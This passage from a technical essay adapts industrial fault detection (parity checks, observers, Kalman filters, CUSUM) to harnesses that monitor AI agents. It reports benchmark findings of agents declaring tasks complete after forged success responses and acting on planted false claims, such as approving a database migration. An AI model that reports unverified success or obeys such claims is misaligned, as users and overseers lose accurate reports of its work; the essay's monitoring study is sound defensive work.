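For the tower, x is the level, u is the net inflow and b converts that inflow into feet per time step, so A = 1, B = b and C = 1. Two readings give O = [1; 1], and w = (−1, 1) satisfies the condition. The parity check is

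r(k) = y(k) − y(k−1) − b u(k−1),

which is the mass balance. For the interval from 9:51 to 11:16, it comes to 8.65 − 8.85 − 42.9 = −43.1 feet.

Setting r(k) to zero and solving for y(k) gives y(k−1) + b u(k−1), an estimate of the current level from other quantities. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, call such an estimate a synthetic measurement, because a monitor can compare it with the real sensor's reading as if it came from a second sensor.

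The check cannot detect an error that is the same in both readings, because the weights −1 and 1 cancel it and leave r(k) unchanged. It therefore misses the initial offset in the transmitter, which already read about 4 feet too low at 9:51. More generally, no parity check over a window can detect errors of the form Oz, where z is any fixed vector, because the faulty readings then match those a healthy system would produce from a different state. Detecting the initial offset would have required a different kind of measurement, such as the pressure at the bottom of the tower, which the Chemical Safety Board lists among those that could have helped.

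The residual in the migration example has the same structure, and the second sensor makes it possible by adding the row that C lacked.

### Which relations survive an imperfect model

A relation is only as reliable as the model behind it. Even with the correct outflow and starting level, the tower balance gives 122 feet at 12:42, 18 feet below the true level, at least partly because the calculation treated volume as constant when heat had expanded the liquid. That error hardly matters when the display shows 8 feet, but the balance would be useless for detecting a 5-foot fault.

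In earlier work, Chow and Willsky had proposed choosing the relation whose residual has the smallest worst-case mean square when nothing has failed. That calculation is difficult, its answer depends on the system's operating point, and it does not readily rank the alternatives. Chow and colleagues give a simpler method, building on flight tests with an F-8 aircraft. Choose L versions of the model that cover the plausible range. For version i, find the space of reading windows that can occur in normal operation, and let Zᵢ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it. Then place these matrices side by side and take the singular value decomposition

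[Z₁ Z₂ … Z_L] = U Σ V′.

Each column uⱼ of U is a candidate relation, and its singular value σⱼ satisfies

σⱼ² = Σᵢ ‖Zᵢ′uⱼ‖².

Each term measures how badly the relation fails under one version of the model when nothing is faulty. The relations with the smallest singular values are therefore the least affected by modelling error, and a relation with a singular value of zero holds exactly in every version.

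For example, an agent that copies files could have three readings that estimate how many files have arrived: the copying tool's count, the number of files listed at the destination, and the disk space used in megabytes, assuming files average 1 MB. If n files arrive and their true average size is either 0.8 or 1.2 MB, the readings are (n, n, 0.8n) or (n, n, 1.2n), and the decomposition gives three singular values.

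| Singular value | Candidate relation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tool's count minus listing | Holds whatever the file size |
| 0.13 | Disk figure against the average of the two counts | Off by about a fifth when nothing is wrong |
| 1.41 | Weighted sum of all three readings | No check at all, because it grows with n |

A less robust relation can detect a fault that the most robust one misses. If the tool creates all the files but leaves half of them empty, the two counts still agree, but the disk figure falls by about half. Chow and colleagues say a less robust check can be worth keeping if it is very sensitive to a particular failure, and they extend the method to find relations whose values stay small under the normal models but grow under a model of that failure.

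### Relations in an agent's task

An agent's task rarely comes with matrices, but software keeps records that must agree with one another. Four checks cover many tasks.

| Check | What must agree | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required calls | The calls the task needs and the calls in the harness's log | A call that the tool acknowledged but that had no effect |
| Read-back | The value written and the value read afterwards | An unwanted change to another record |
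| Reconciliation | Records sent, and records present plus records rejected | A lost record offset by a duplicate |
| State difference | The changes the task requires and the changes that occurred | A change outside the part of the state compared |

The check on required calls uses the fewest resources because it does not interact with the environment. It catches an agent that confirms a refund without calling the refund tool, provided the harness, rather than the agent, keeps the log. It should also compare each call's arguments with those the task requires, since the agent could call the refund tool with the wrong card.

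A read-back has to check where the data is finally stored. A lagging copy of the database can return the old value after a successful write and cause a false alarm. A page already loaded in the browser may show what the agent typed even if the server didn't save it.

For a state difference, the harness takes a snapshot before the agent starts and another when it finishes, then compares the changes between them with the changes the task requires. Required changes that didn't happen are missing, and changes the task didn't require are unwanted. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents in a similar way. In one of its tasks, the agent must mark all five unread invoice emails as read. It fails if it marks only four, because a required change is missing, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message, because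 the extra change is unwanted.

Yin and colleagues tested six agents that read web pages as text. In 18% of the failures they classified, the agent had made every required change but also broken a rule about what to leave alone. A check that looked only for the required changes would have passed all of these runs. If the harness takes E from the agent's own report, the comparison can show that the report is accurate but not that the agent did what the user asked.

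For the migration, the relation is a balance:

records sent = records present + records rejected

The agent sent 10,000 records and the target reported no rejections, so the target should contain 10,000. It contains only 9,700, which leaves 300 unaccounted for. If the target had reported rejecting those 300, the records present and the rejections would add up to the number sent. The task would still be unfinished, but a monitor that counted the rejections would show that.

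The noisy sensor measures the 9,700 only approximately. Its error in each batch has a standard deviation of 10. These errors are independent, so their variances add, and the accumulated error after n batches has a standard deviation of 10√n.

| After batch | True gap | Standard deviation of accumulated noise | Gap divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 5 | 64 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 100 | 77 | 1.3 |
| 80 | 200 | 89 | 2.2 |
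| 100 | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |

At the end of the run, the gap of 300 is three times the standard deviation of the noise. If no records were missing and the noise followed a bell curve, a measured gap of 300 or more would occur in about one run in 740. The final count is strong evidence of a loss, but it comes only after the agent has moved the last batch. In about one faulty run in six, noise would bring the measured gap below 200.

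Comparing identifiers instead of counts would avoid most of this noise. If every record keeps its identifier from the source table, a query can list the source identifiers that are missing from the target, and rows added by other programs don't affect the result. Unless those programs also delete migrated records, the query would find 5 missing identifiers after batch 41 and 300 at the end. It would also find losses that a count misses because duplicate rows offset them. Not every table has such identifiers, and an agent may not have permission to read them, so the example keeps the noisy sensor.

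### An acknowledgement is not a measurement

The migration monitor was wrong because it summed acknowledgements, each of which showed only that the target had received a batch, not that it had stored the records. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced the same problem on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened when pressure in the cooling system rose, then failed to close when it fell. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators believed that it had closed and did not heed other signs that it was open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. Worried that the system was filling with water, they also cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor core was severely damaged.

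In the notation above, let x be the valve's position and u the command. A position sensor gives y = x, so the residual y − u can detect a stuck valve by moving away from zero. The light gave y = u, so the residual was zero whatever the valve did.

A simple test for any reading in an agent loop is whether it would have been different if the action had failed. A count from a fresh query of the saved data passes this test, but a success code that the server sends before it saves the data does not. Some acknowledgements also pass, such as a database's report of how many rows it changed.

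Paperwork can also fail the test. At Texas City, the maintenance system let staff close a work order without doing the work. Before the startup, a supervisor stopped the technicians' alarm checks for lack of time, then initialled the procedure to mark them complete. An agent that ticks off items on its own to-do list produces the same kind of evidence.

Yin and colleagues measured what agents do when an acknowledgement is false. They built 519 tasks on seven websites and ran each task twice, once normally and once with a controlled disruption. One type of disruption sent the agent a forged success response while leaving the server's data unchanged. The six text-reading agents met this disruption in 504 runs and failed 70% of them, with failure rates between 62% and 94% for individual models. The same agents failed about 44% of all the tasks on the unmodified websites, so the forgery did not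 cause all of these failures.

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged response and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. Checking the status would have exposed the problem, because Yin and colleagues allowed only disruptions that an agent could detect and work around. They recommend rereading the relevant state before finishing. An attacker who also forged the later reading could defeat this check.

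Across all types of disruption, between 54% and 85% of the runs that these agents declared finished had failed. The disruptions lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the agents' rates fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set.

### Agents that act on a single claim

A second source of evidence helps only if the agent consults it. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks in which a file, web page or tool response contained a plausible but false claim. In every case, the agent could have found the truth with the tools it had. The benchmark, EnvTrustBench, has 55 cases, each run five times with 14 combinations of model and agent software. Agents acted on the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%).

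EnvTrustBench's *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* (2026) includes a group of cases in which an agent must decide whether a database migration may go ahead. The agent should block the migration until authoritative evidence shows that the database is ready, but a misleading observation claims that the compatibility checks have passed. Eight of the 14 combinations of agent and model approved the migration in every run, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 never approved it. In the run that Sheng and colleagues examined closely, Claude Code read a downloaded helper program, saw that running it would overwrite the decision, and consulted the current authority records first.

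This habit did not carry over to other tasks. The same combination followed the false claim in every run of two other groups of cases, one of them about choosing the right source for a billing ledger. Its overall rate of following the false claim, 55.3%, was still the lowest of the 14 combinations.

These figures come from stress tests, so they are poor evidence of how often agents meet false claims in ordinary work. The researchers also used the results of each round to design the next, which may have made the later cases harder. The benchmark does show that giving an agent a way to check claims does not ensure that it catches the false ones.

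Current agent software does not make up for this. Sheng and colleagues inspected the code of four open-source agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. All four could block an action that the agent lacked permission to take, but none could require the agent to corroborate a claim before acting on it. If the harness runs the read-back or reconciliation itself, the check happens whether or not the agent decides to do it.

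### Where relations run out

All of these checks need a quantity that must take a particular value if the work is done. Few such quantities exist when the task is to research a market or make a program easier to maintain. The benchmarks above provide little evidence about such tasks because they include only tasks that a program can score. Sheng and colleagues included a case only if the correct path, the false path and the opportunity to verify could all be observed and scored by machine.

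Even when a report's quality is a matter of judgement, a program can check that it has all the requested sections, that its figures add up and that its quotations appear in the sources. These checks are necessary but not sufficient, so a poor report can pass them all. If a harness uses them as its definition of success, it will stop at the first report that passes, even if that report is poor.

When no relation covers the main point of a task, the harness can at least mark the result as unverified instead of complete and pass it to a person. The Chemical Safety Board cites similar advice from Henry Kister, an authority on distillation towers, that a plant should not proceed with a startup without a reliable level indication.

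A specification can also omit something that matters, which is harder to notice because every check passes. Suppose the migration moves all 10,000 records but shifts every timestamp by an hour. Counts, identifiers and totals all agree, and the error is found only if someone compares the timestamps. At Texas City, none of the three hazard analyses of the unit had identified that overfilling the tower could send liquid through the relief valves and into the vent stack. The tower's level instruments were not on the list of critical instruments, and they were poorly maintained as a result.

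## Predicting what the tools should return

An *observer* is a model that runs alongside the system, predicts each reading before it arrives, and uses the prediction error to correct a running estimate of the system's state. This differs from a parity relation, which checks readings against each other within a fixed window. In an agent loop, the harness would predict what a tool should return before the agent calls it, then compare the prediction with the response.

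### One step of an observer

The standard form is the Luenberger observer, named after the engineer David Luenberger. Lecture slides by Chen, *Observer and Observer State Feedback*, divide each step into a prediction and a correction. Let x̂(k|k) be the estimate of the state at step k, using all readings up to step k. When the agent takes action u(k), the observer does the following:

1. Predict the state: x̂(k+1|k) = A x̂(k|k) + B u(k)
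2. Predict the reading: ŷ(k+1) = C x̂(k+1|k)
3. Take the *innovation*, the reading received minus the reading predicted: γ(k+1) = y(k+1) − ŷ(k+1)
4. Correct the estimate: x̂(k+1|k+1) = x̂(k+1|k) + L γ(k+1)

The gain L sets how far the reading moves the estimate. If the reading measures the state directly, the estimate becomes the reading when L = 1, and the reading has no effect when L = 0. The innovation is also a residual, because it stays near zero while the model and the sensors are both right.

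Without noise or faults, the estimation error e = x − x̂ changes from one step to the next according to

e(k+1) = (A − LCA) e(k).

If the system is observable and A is invertible, an engineer can choose L to make this error die away at any desired rate. Without the correction, the error follows e(k+1) = A e(k), and the engineer cannot control it. Chen writes that such uncorrected, or open-loop, observers "look simple but do not work in practice".

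The monitor in the migration example is an open-loop observer because it never compares its count with the table. For a count, A = 1, so an error never shrinks.

### A gain that hides the fault

Suppose the harness corrects the count using the second sensor. The state is the number of rows the table has gained, and the reading is the running total of the sensor's measurements. The model still adds 100 per batch, but from batch 41 only 95 arrive. Leaving out the noise for now, each innovation consists of what remains of the last one after the correction, minus the 5 newly missing rows:

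γ(k+1) = (1 − L) γ(k) − 5

The innovation stops changing when γ = (1 − L)γ − 5, which gives γ = −5/L. Its size settles at 10 for L = 0.5 and 50 for L = 0.1.

The noise also depends on the gain L. Part of each batch's random error carries over into later innovations, so their normal standard deviation is 10/√(L(2 − L)).

| Gain L | Settled size of innovation | Normal scatter | Size divided by scatter | Batches to reach 90% of settled size | Average excess in corrected count |
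|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 22.9 | 2.2 | 22 | 45 |

An observer with a high gain produces an accurate count but hides the fault, because it absorbs each loss into its estimate almost as soon as the loss occurs. With a low gain, the count is less accurate but the innovation stands out from the noise. A harness that needs both can run two observers on the same readings, one with a high gain for the count and one with a low gain for the alarm.

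The two earlier residuals are the extreme cases. With L = 0, the innovation is the gap between the two running totals. With L = 1, it is the difference for a single batch, with its sign reversed. The L = 1 case is an instance of a general result that *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) cites: a parity relation is equivalent to an observer whose error vanishes in a finite number of steps.

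An intermediate gain can give an earlier warning than either extreme. At batch 60, the innovation for L = 0.1 averages 44, which is 1.9 times its normal scatter, while the gap between the running totals is 1.3 times its noise. The difference arises because the observer gradually discards noise from before the fault that the running total keeps.

Engineers usually want an observer used for control to be fast. A common rule, according to an IEEE overview, is to make the estimation error decay three to five times faster than the slowest part of the controlled system. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, points out that this rule does not apply to an observer used only for diagnosis. Engineers can make such an observer slow enough to filter out noise.

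### What the Kalman filter adds

The Luenberger equations leave the choice of L to the engineer. The Kalman filter uses the same prediction and correction, but calculates the gain from the noise. It also calculates how large the innovations should be when nothing is wrong. In the version that Willsky (1984) gives in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, Q is the covariance of the noise in the state, R is the covariance of the noise in the readings, and P is the covariance of the estimation error:

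P(k+1|k) = A P(k|k) A′ + Q

V(k+1) = C P(k+1|k) C′ + R

K(k+1) = P(k+1|k) C′ V(k+1)⁻¹

P(k+1|k+1) = P(k+1|k) − K(k+1) C P(k+1|k)

The first line makes the estimate less certain after each prediction, and the last makes it more certain after each correction. V is the expected covariance of the innovation. The gain K replaces L and is large when the prediction is uncertain compared with the reading.

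In the migration example, the other programs actually change the number of rows, so their activity is noise in the state, with Q = 10² = 100. If the row count is exact, then R = 0, K = 1 and V = 100. If each count also has an independent error with a standard deviation of about 14 (R = 200), K settles at 0.5 and V at 400, so innovations normally have a standard deviation of 20.

The less accurate count lowers the gain, but this does not make the fault easier to detect. In the steady state of this example, V = Q/K², so the expected scatter is 10/K. The fault shifts the innovation by 5/K, which is half the scatter however accurate the count is. The Kalman gain gives the most accurate estimate, but a different gain may be better for raising an alarm.

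When the model is right, the innovations of a Kalman filter are white, meaning that past innovations don't help predict the next one. If they did, the filter could have used the pattern to make a better prediction. Willsky notes that when the model is wrong, the innovations also contain errors caused by the model, and they stop being white. After batch 41, for example, −5 is a better guess for the next innovation than 0.

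A second check compares the size of the innovation with its expected size by computing γ′V⁻¹γ. For a single reading, this is the squared innovation divided by its expected variance, and it averages 1 when the model is right. In the migration with K = 1, the average rises only to (100 + 25)/100 = 1.25 after the fault. One batch is therefore very weak evidence of a fault, and the harness needs a rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to indicate one.

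Noise in software rarely follows the bell curve that the usual probability calculations assume. Willsky used this quantity to compare filters built on different models, and reported good results in several applications where the noise was clearly not Gaussian. A harness still needs a realistic value for V, because ordinary noise will look like a fault if V is too small.

### Offsets that leave no trace

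An observer can correct an estimate only if the readings contain the necessary information. Suppose a script counts the records in a file but adds a constant error b, so that y = x + b. The state to estimate is then x and b together. The count x changes only by the known number of records the agent adds, and b does not change, so A is the identity matrix. Because y is the sum of x and b, C = [1 1]. C and CA are therefore the same row, and the observability test gives rank 1 instead of 2, as it did with the acknowledgements. A reading of 500 could mean 500 records and no offset, or 499 records and a header line. More readings from the same script do not help, just as the tower's balance did not reveal the transmitter's initial offset. An observer that starts from the script's first reading will have innovations of zero throughout, whatever the value of b.

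An offset that appears partway through produces only a brief signal. If the script starts overcounting by 20, an observer with L = 0.5 produces innovations of 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 before the signal is lost in the noise, and by then the estimate is almost 20 too high. Nyberg calls a fault detectable if it affects the residual at all, and strongly detectable if a constant fault keeps the residual nonzero. The offset is only weakly detectable. Nyberg shows that this is a property of the system, so no choice of gain or redesign of the residual would make the signal last.

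A second, unbiased sensor solves the problem. If it gives y₂ = x, then C has the rows [1 1] and [1 0], its rank is 2, and subtracting y₂ from the first sensor's reading gives b. But if the second sensor has its own unknown offset, there are three unknowns and the rank is still 2, so the readings no longer determine b. For example, two scripts that both count the header line will agree on the wrong count.

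Some systems need no second sensor because the state and the offset behave differently over time. Suppose a room loses a tenth of its excess temperature over the outside air every hour, before counting the heat the heater adds. Then A has 0.9 and 1 on its diagonal, and stacking C on CA gives the rows [1 1] and [0.9 1], which have rank 2. If the thermometer reads 5 degrees high, the heat loss calculated from its readings does not match the heater's output. The fuel bill in the earlier thermostat example is useful for the same reason. A count of records does not decay this way, so an offset in the count looks exactly like extra records.

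### Ignoring a disturbance and its cost

Sometimes a large, unpredictable disturbance affects the readings. For example, a scheduled job might add or delete thousands of rows while the agent migrates its records. Treating the job as noise would make Q so large that a loss of 5 records per batch would be undetectable.

An *unknown-input observer*, also called a disturbance-decoupled observer, combines the readings so that the disturbance cancels out. If the table has gained x + d rows, where d is the number the job added, and the job's log records d, then subtracting the second reading from the first leaves x. The observer therefore needs no model of when the job runs or what it does.

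Each disturbance uses up some of the redundancy in the readings. Gustafsson, in *Statistical Signal Processing Approaches to Fault Detection*, gives a lower limit on the number of independent residuals that remain. With n_y readings per step, n_d disturbances, n_x state variables and a window of N steps, at least

N(n_y − n_d) − n_x

residuals remain. With two readings, one state variable and a window of three steps, there are five independent residuals if nothing has to cancel, but the guarantee falls to two if there is one disturbance. With one reading and one disturbance, the formula gives −1, so it guarantees nothing. In the migration, a harness with only the row count would have no residual left, because a target that drops 5 records and a job that deletes 5 rows produce the same reading.

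The same confusion can occur with more readings. An observer that is insensitive to a disturbance is also insensitive to any fault that affects the readings in exactly the same way. Under Sheikhi and colleagues' condition, a fault is detectable only if no combination of the unknown state and the disturbances could produce the same effect.

Cancelling one influence can also make a residual more sensitive to noise. Gustafsson simulated an electric motor with two possible faults and built two residuals, each designed to respond to only one of them. The residuals separated the faults perfectly without measurement noise, but a small amount of noise made the diagnosis "more or less random". Lengthening the data window from two steps to three separated the faults better, but the window then took longer to fill with faulty data.

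Venkateswaran and Kravaris (2025) show in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* that the conditions for detecting a fault and estimating its size are stricter than those for detection alone. The designer must also know in advance what form the fault will take, such as a sudden step or a steady drift.

### A model for a software agent

Engineers can use physics to model a tank or a motor, but a software agent needs some other way to predict what its next action will do.

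The simplest model is a post-condition, a fact that must be true after a successful call. After an agent deletes a customer's record, a search for that customer should return nothing. After it sends a batch of 100 new records, the table should contain 100 more. A programmer can write these conditions as code that gives the same answer every time. A post-condition covers only the parts of the state it mentions, so a call that meets it may still have changed something else.

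With a simulator, the harness can predict much more by running the tool's code on a copy of the relevant state. It then compares the result with what happens in the real system. The harness needs the code and a copy of the state, which it usually can't get for another company's website. The simulator may also have the same faults as the tool. If a bug in the tool's code drops 5 records per batch, the simulator will drop them too, and the innovation will be zero. But the innovation will reveal the loss if the real database drops the records because of a setting that the copy lacks.

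A third option is to train a predictor on records of past calls. Some of the innovation will then come from the predictor's own errors. Designers of engineered systems can reduce this problem by choosing a robust residual, as with the parity relations above. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method in which designers measure the model's errors on data known to be free of faults, from the real system or a detailed simulator.

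A language model may be the most convenient option, because it can read a tool's code and needs no special training for each tool. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received the full state before a tool call, the call itself and the code that implements it, and had to predict the tool's response and every change to the state. *EnvSimBench* then compared the predictions with the result of running the code.

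The main test had 400 calls from 167 simulated environments, such as a fund manager's records and a login system. The models correctly predicted the resulting state for 99–100% of calls that changed nothing, but for only 10–23% of calls that changed something. A larger test, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows how accuracy fell.

| Changes made by the call | Share of resulting states predicted correctly (range across seven models) |
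|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The decline is uneven because the number of changes is only a rough measure of difficulty. In the main test, when models correctly predicted calls with many changes, those calls mostly repeated one simple change, such as blocking each day in a range of dates. The near-perfect score for calls that change nothing may overstate the models' ability, because many models predicted no changes even for calls that made five or more.

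Some errors were unavoidable, because a prediction counted as correct only if the whole state matched, and no model can work out from the code exactly what time the clock will show. In one call that verified a login code, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that would change but got a timestamp wrong by 34 seconds. Timestamps and other unpredictable values, such as automatically generated identifiers, appeared in 23–28% of the failed predictions for calls with three or more changes. A monitor could leave these fields out of the comparison, but most of the failures did not involve them.

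In other cases, the models applied rules that the code did not contain. One call added three wildlife observations made more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, and three other models predicted that it would reject their valid latitudes. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because a task was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

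An observer built on these predictions would raise far too many false alarms. If it compared the whole predicted state with the real one, it would find a discrepancy on about three-quarters of the sound calls that changed the state, even with the best model. Letting the models reason at length before answering raised their accuracy only to 19–25%. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues' results give no reason to trust such a predictor without testing it on the tools in question.

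Comparing only the tool's response would reduce the alarms but wouldn't make the state estimate more accurate. For calls with five changes, GLM-5 predicted the exact response 90% of the time and the resulting state 2% of the time. An observer's innovation could therefore be zero while its state estimate was wrong, because a response such as "code verified" contains little information about which fields changed.

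Liu and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from environments outside the test. It predicted 45.3% of all resulting states correctly, slightly more than the 42.3% of the best large model. Both figures include calls that changed nothing. The small model did better on calls with one to four changes, but was right on only 2% of calls with five.

Running code is more reliable than asking a model to predict what the code will do. A language model may therefore be more useful for drafting post-conditions, which a programmer can review and the harness can run after every call.

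### An estimate that new evidence never corrects

A good prediction is useless if the loop ignores the innovation, which is the difference between the predicted reading and the actual one. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports this failure in agents that use Reflexion. In this method, an agent that fails a task writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The explanation is an estimate of the agent's situation, and the next attempt supplies new readings that could correct it.

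The researchers studied existing records of agents working in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. The agents were built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. In 50 tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote at least one explanation. In 16 of these, at least half of the explanations after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 explanations for these 16 tasks named the object the agent was supposed to handle.

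One task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. The environment displayed this task at the start of every attempt, but all 14 of the agent's explanations were about a tomato and a microwave. In the terms used above, the innovation was large each time, but the gain was close to zero.

Erasing the agent's memory before each attempt tested whether the false explanations caused the failures. The agent then solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt; those two took seven and eight attempts when it kept its memory. It still failed to solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so the false explanations were clearly harmful in only two tasks.

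Dixit and colleagues then changed how the agent wrote its explanations. A program searched the record of each attempt for actions that had no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the prompt. The share of explanations that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average share of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%. The new prompt also restated the task at the top, so the extracted failures may not explain all of the improvement.

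The agent solved only three of the 16 tasks with this change. Without it, GPT-4o mini, a newer model, named the right object in every explanation but solved only two. Correcting the estimate removed one cause of failure, but the agents still had to find actions that worked.

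## Deciding when a discrepancy is large enough

A harness that monitors the migration's residual has to detect a loss of 5 records per batch in readings that scatter by 10 when nothing is wrong. Any alarm rule can raise false alarms, miss the fault, or detect it only after much of the damage is done. A long enough delay amounts to a miss, because a job of 100 batches ends before a rule that takes 150 batches to detect the fault can raise an alarm.

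Engineers describe a rule by two averages. The *average run length* is the average number of readings before a false alarm when nothing is faulty, and the *detection delay* is the average number of readings from the start of a fault to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before an alarm lengthens both. The usual aim, described in *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022), is to set a minimum average run length and then look for the rule with the shortest detection delay.

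### A fixed threshold on each residual

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single residual r(k) exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 records and the noise follows a bell curve, with Z standing for a standard normal variable. The chance of an alarm on any one batch is

- healthy: P(Z > 30/10) = 0.00135, or one alarm in 741 batches
- faulty: P(Z > (30 − 5)/10) = 0.00621, or one alarm in 161 batches

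The target would drop 805 records in 161 batches. The example has only 60 faulty batches, and the chance of at least one alarm in them is 1 − (1 − 0.00621)^60, or 31%. More than two-thirds of faulty runs would therefore finish with 300 records missing and no alarm.

Lowering the threshold to 20 cuts the delay to 15 batches, but false alarms then come every 44 batches, or about twice in each healthy run. The rule is weak because it tests each batch separately, and a single reading of 95 rows is much weaker evidence of a fault than forty readings that average 95.

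### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that adds up the evidence and stops as soon as there is enough. The *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, here that the residual averages 0 and that it averages 5. After each batch, the harness computes how much more likely the readings so far would be with the fault than without it. For bell-curve noise, the logarithm of this ratio Λ is a simple sum:

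ln Λ(k) = (5/10²) Σᵢ [r(i) − 2.5]

The designer chooses α, the tolerated chance of calling a healthy run faulty, and β, the tolerated chance of calling a faulty run healthy. The harness then follows three rules:

- if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, declare a fault
- if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), declare the run healthy
- otherwise, wait for another batch

Maghsoodloo (2013) explains the upper limit, c, in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. Every sequence of readings that ends in a declared fault is at least c times as likely with the fault as without it. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ cα, so c can be at most (1 − β)/α.

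With α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits on Λ are 18 and 0.105, which correspond to sums of r(i) − 2.5 of about 58 and −45 records. The test takes about 19 batches on average if the fault is present from the first batch, and about 16 if there is no fault. A test with the number of batches fixed in advance would need 35 for the same error rates.

In the migration, however, the fault begins at batch 41, by which time the test has usually stopped with a result of healthy. Even if the test continues past the lower limit, the sum falls by 2.5 per healthy batch to about −100 after batch 40, and the next 40 faulty batches only bring it back to zero. Wald's test suits a question with a definite starting moment, such as which of two disagreeing sensors has failed, and the F-8 aircraft used it for that.

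### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page's *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, published in 1954, solves the problem of the late start by never letting the sum fall below zero:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − c), with S(0) = 0

The harness raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Subtracting c pulls the sum down while the process is healthy. The best value for c is half the shift the designer wants to detect, which is 2.5 here, as in Wald's test. Resetting S to zero discards old evidence that the process was healthy. Wang and Xie show that this is equivalent to computing Wald's sum from every possible starting batch and keeping the largest, but the harness needs to store only one number.

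Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an approximation for the average number of batches before an alarm, due to the statistician David Siegmund. Let b be h divided by the standard deviation, and let a be c minus the actual shift, also divided by the standard deviation. Then

average ≈ [exp(2a(b + 1.166)) − 2a(b + 1.166) − 1] / (2a²)

For c = 2.5 and h = 80, b is 8. With no fault, a is 0.25 and 2a(b + 1.166) is 4.583. With a shift of 5, a is −0.25 and only the sign of that term changes:

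- healthy: (97.8 − 4.583 − 1)/0.125 ≈ 738 batches
- faulty: (0.01 + 4.583 − 1)/0.125 ≈ 28.7 batches

Tables from the software company SAS, computed numerically, give 737 and 28.8. The comparison below adds a stricter version of each rule.

| Rule | Batches between false alarms | Batches to notice the fault | Records lost by then | Chance of an alarm before batch 100 ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 30 | 741 | 161 | 805 | 31% |
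| CUSUM, h = 80 | 737 | 28.8 | 144 | about 95% |
| Threshold of 33 | 2,069 | 391 | 1,957 | 14% |
| CUSUM, h = 100 | 2,072 | 36.7 | 184 | about 88% |

The losses for the threshold rules apply to jobs that run at least as long as the average delay. In the example, CUSUM typically raises its alarm around batch 69, when the target is missing about 144 records.

Making false alarms nearly three times rarer adds 8 batches to CUSUM's delay and 230 to the fixed threshold's. Wang and Xie give a theoretical limit that explains the difference. When the interval γ between false alarms is very long, no rule can have an average delay much below ln γ / D, where D measures how much evidence each reading supplies. For a shift of size δ in readings whose noise has standard deviation σ, D = δ²/(2σ²), which is 0.125 here. The minimum delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the interval and quadruples when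 the shift is halved. At an interval of 737 batches the formula is inaccurate, giving a delay of 53 batches instead of 29. It is better for judging how a change in the interval or the shift affects the delay than for predicting the delay itself.

The fixed threshold is faster for large faults. If the target dropped 30 records per batch, the threshold of 30 would take 2 batches on average to detect the fault, and CUSUM would take 3.5. The online chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that engineers often run both for this reason. A harness that runs both also gets the false alarms of both.

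CUSUM also helps with the repair. The fault probably began just after S was last at zero, so the harness can check the batches from around that point. The average loss per batch over the N batches since then is about c + S/N. If S reaches 84 after 30 batches, the estimate is 2.5 + 84/30, or 5.3 records. After a repair, the harness can restart S at h/2 instead of zero in case the repair failed. In an example in the same chapter, this head start cut the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms fell only from 465 to 430.

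These figures assume that each error is independent of the last. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 readings produced one in 38 when half of each deviation carried over to the next. The innovations of the observer with L = 0.5 carry over in the same way, so a harness should not feed them to a CUSUM with limits from the standard tables. Those tables do apply to the single-batch difference, because its errors are independent. When errors carry over, the usual remedy is to fit a model of the carry-over and test the model's prediction errors.

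### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A fixed threshold and a CUSUM both raise false alarms at some rate, so more of them accumulate in a longer run. At about one per 740 batches, roughly one healthy run in eight would have a false alarm within 100 batches, and about three in four would within 1,000.

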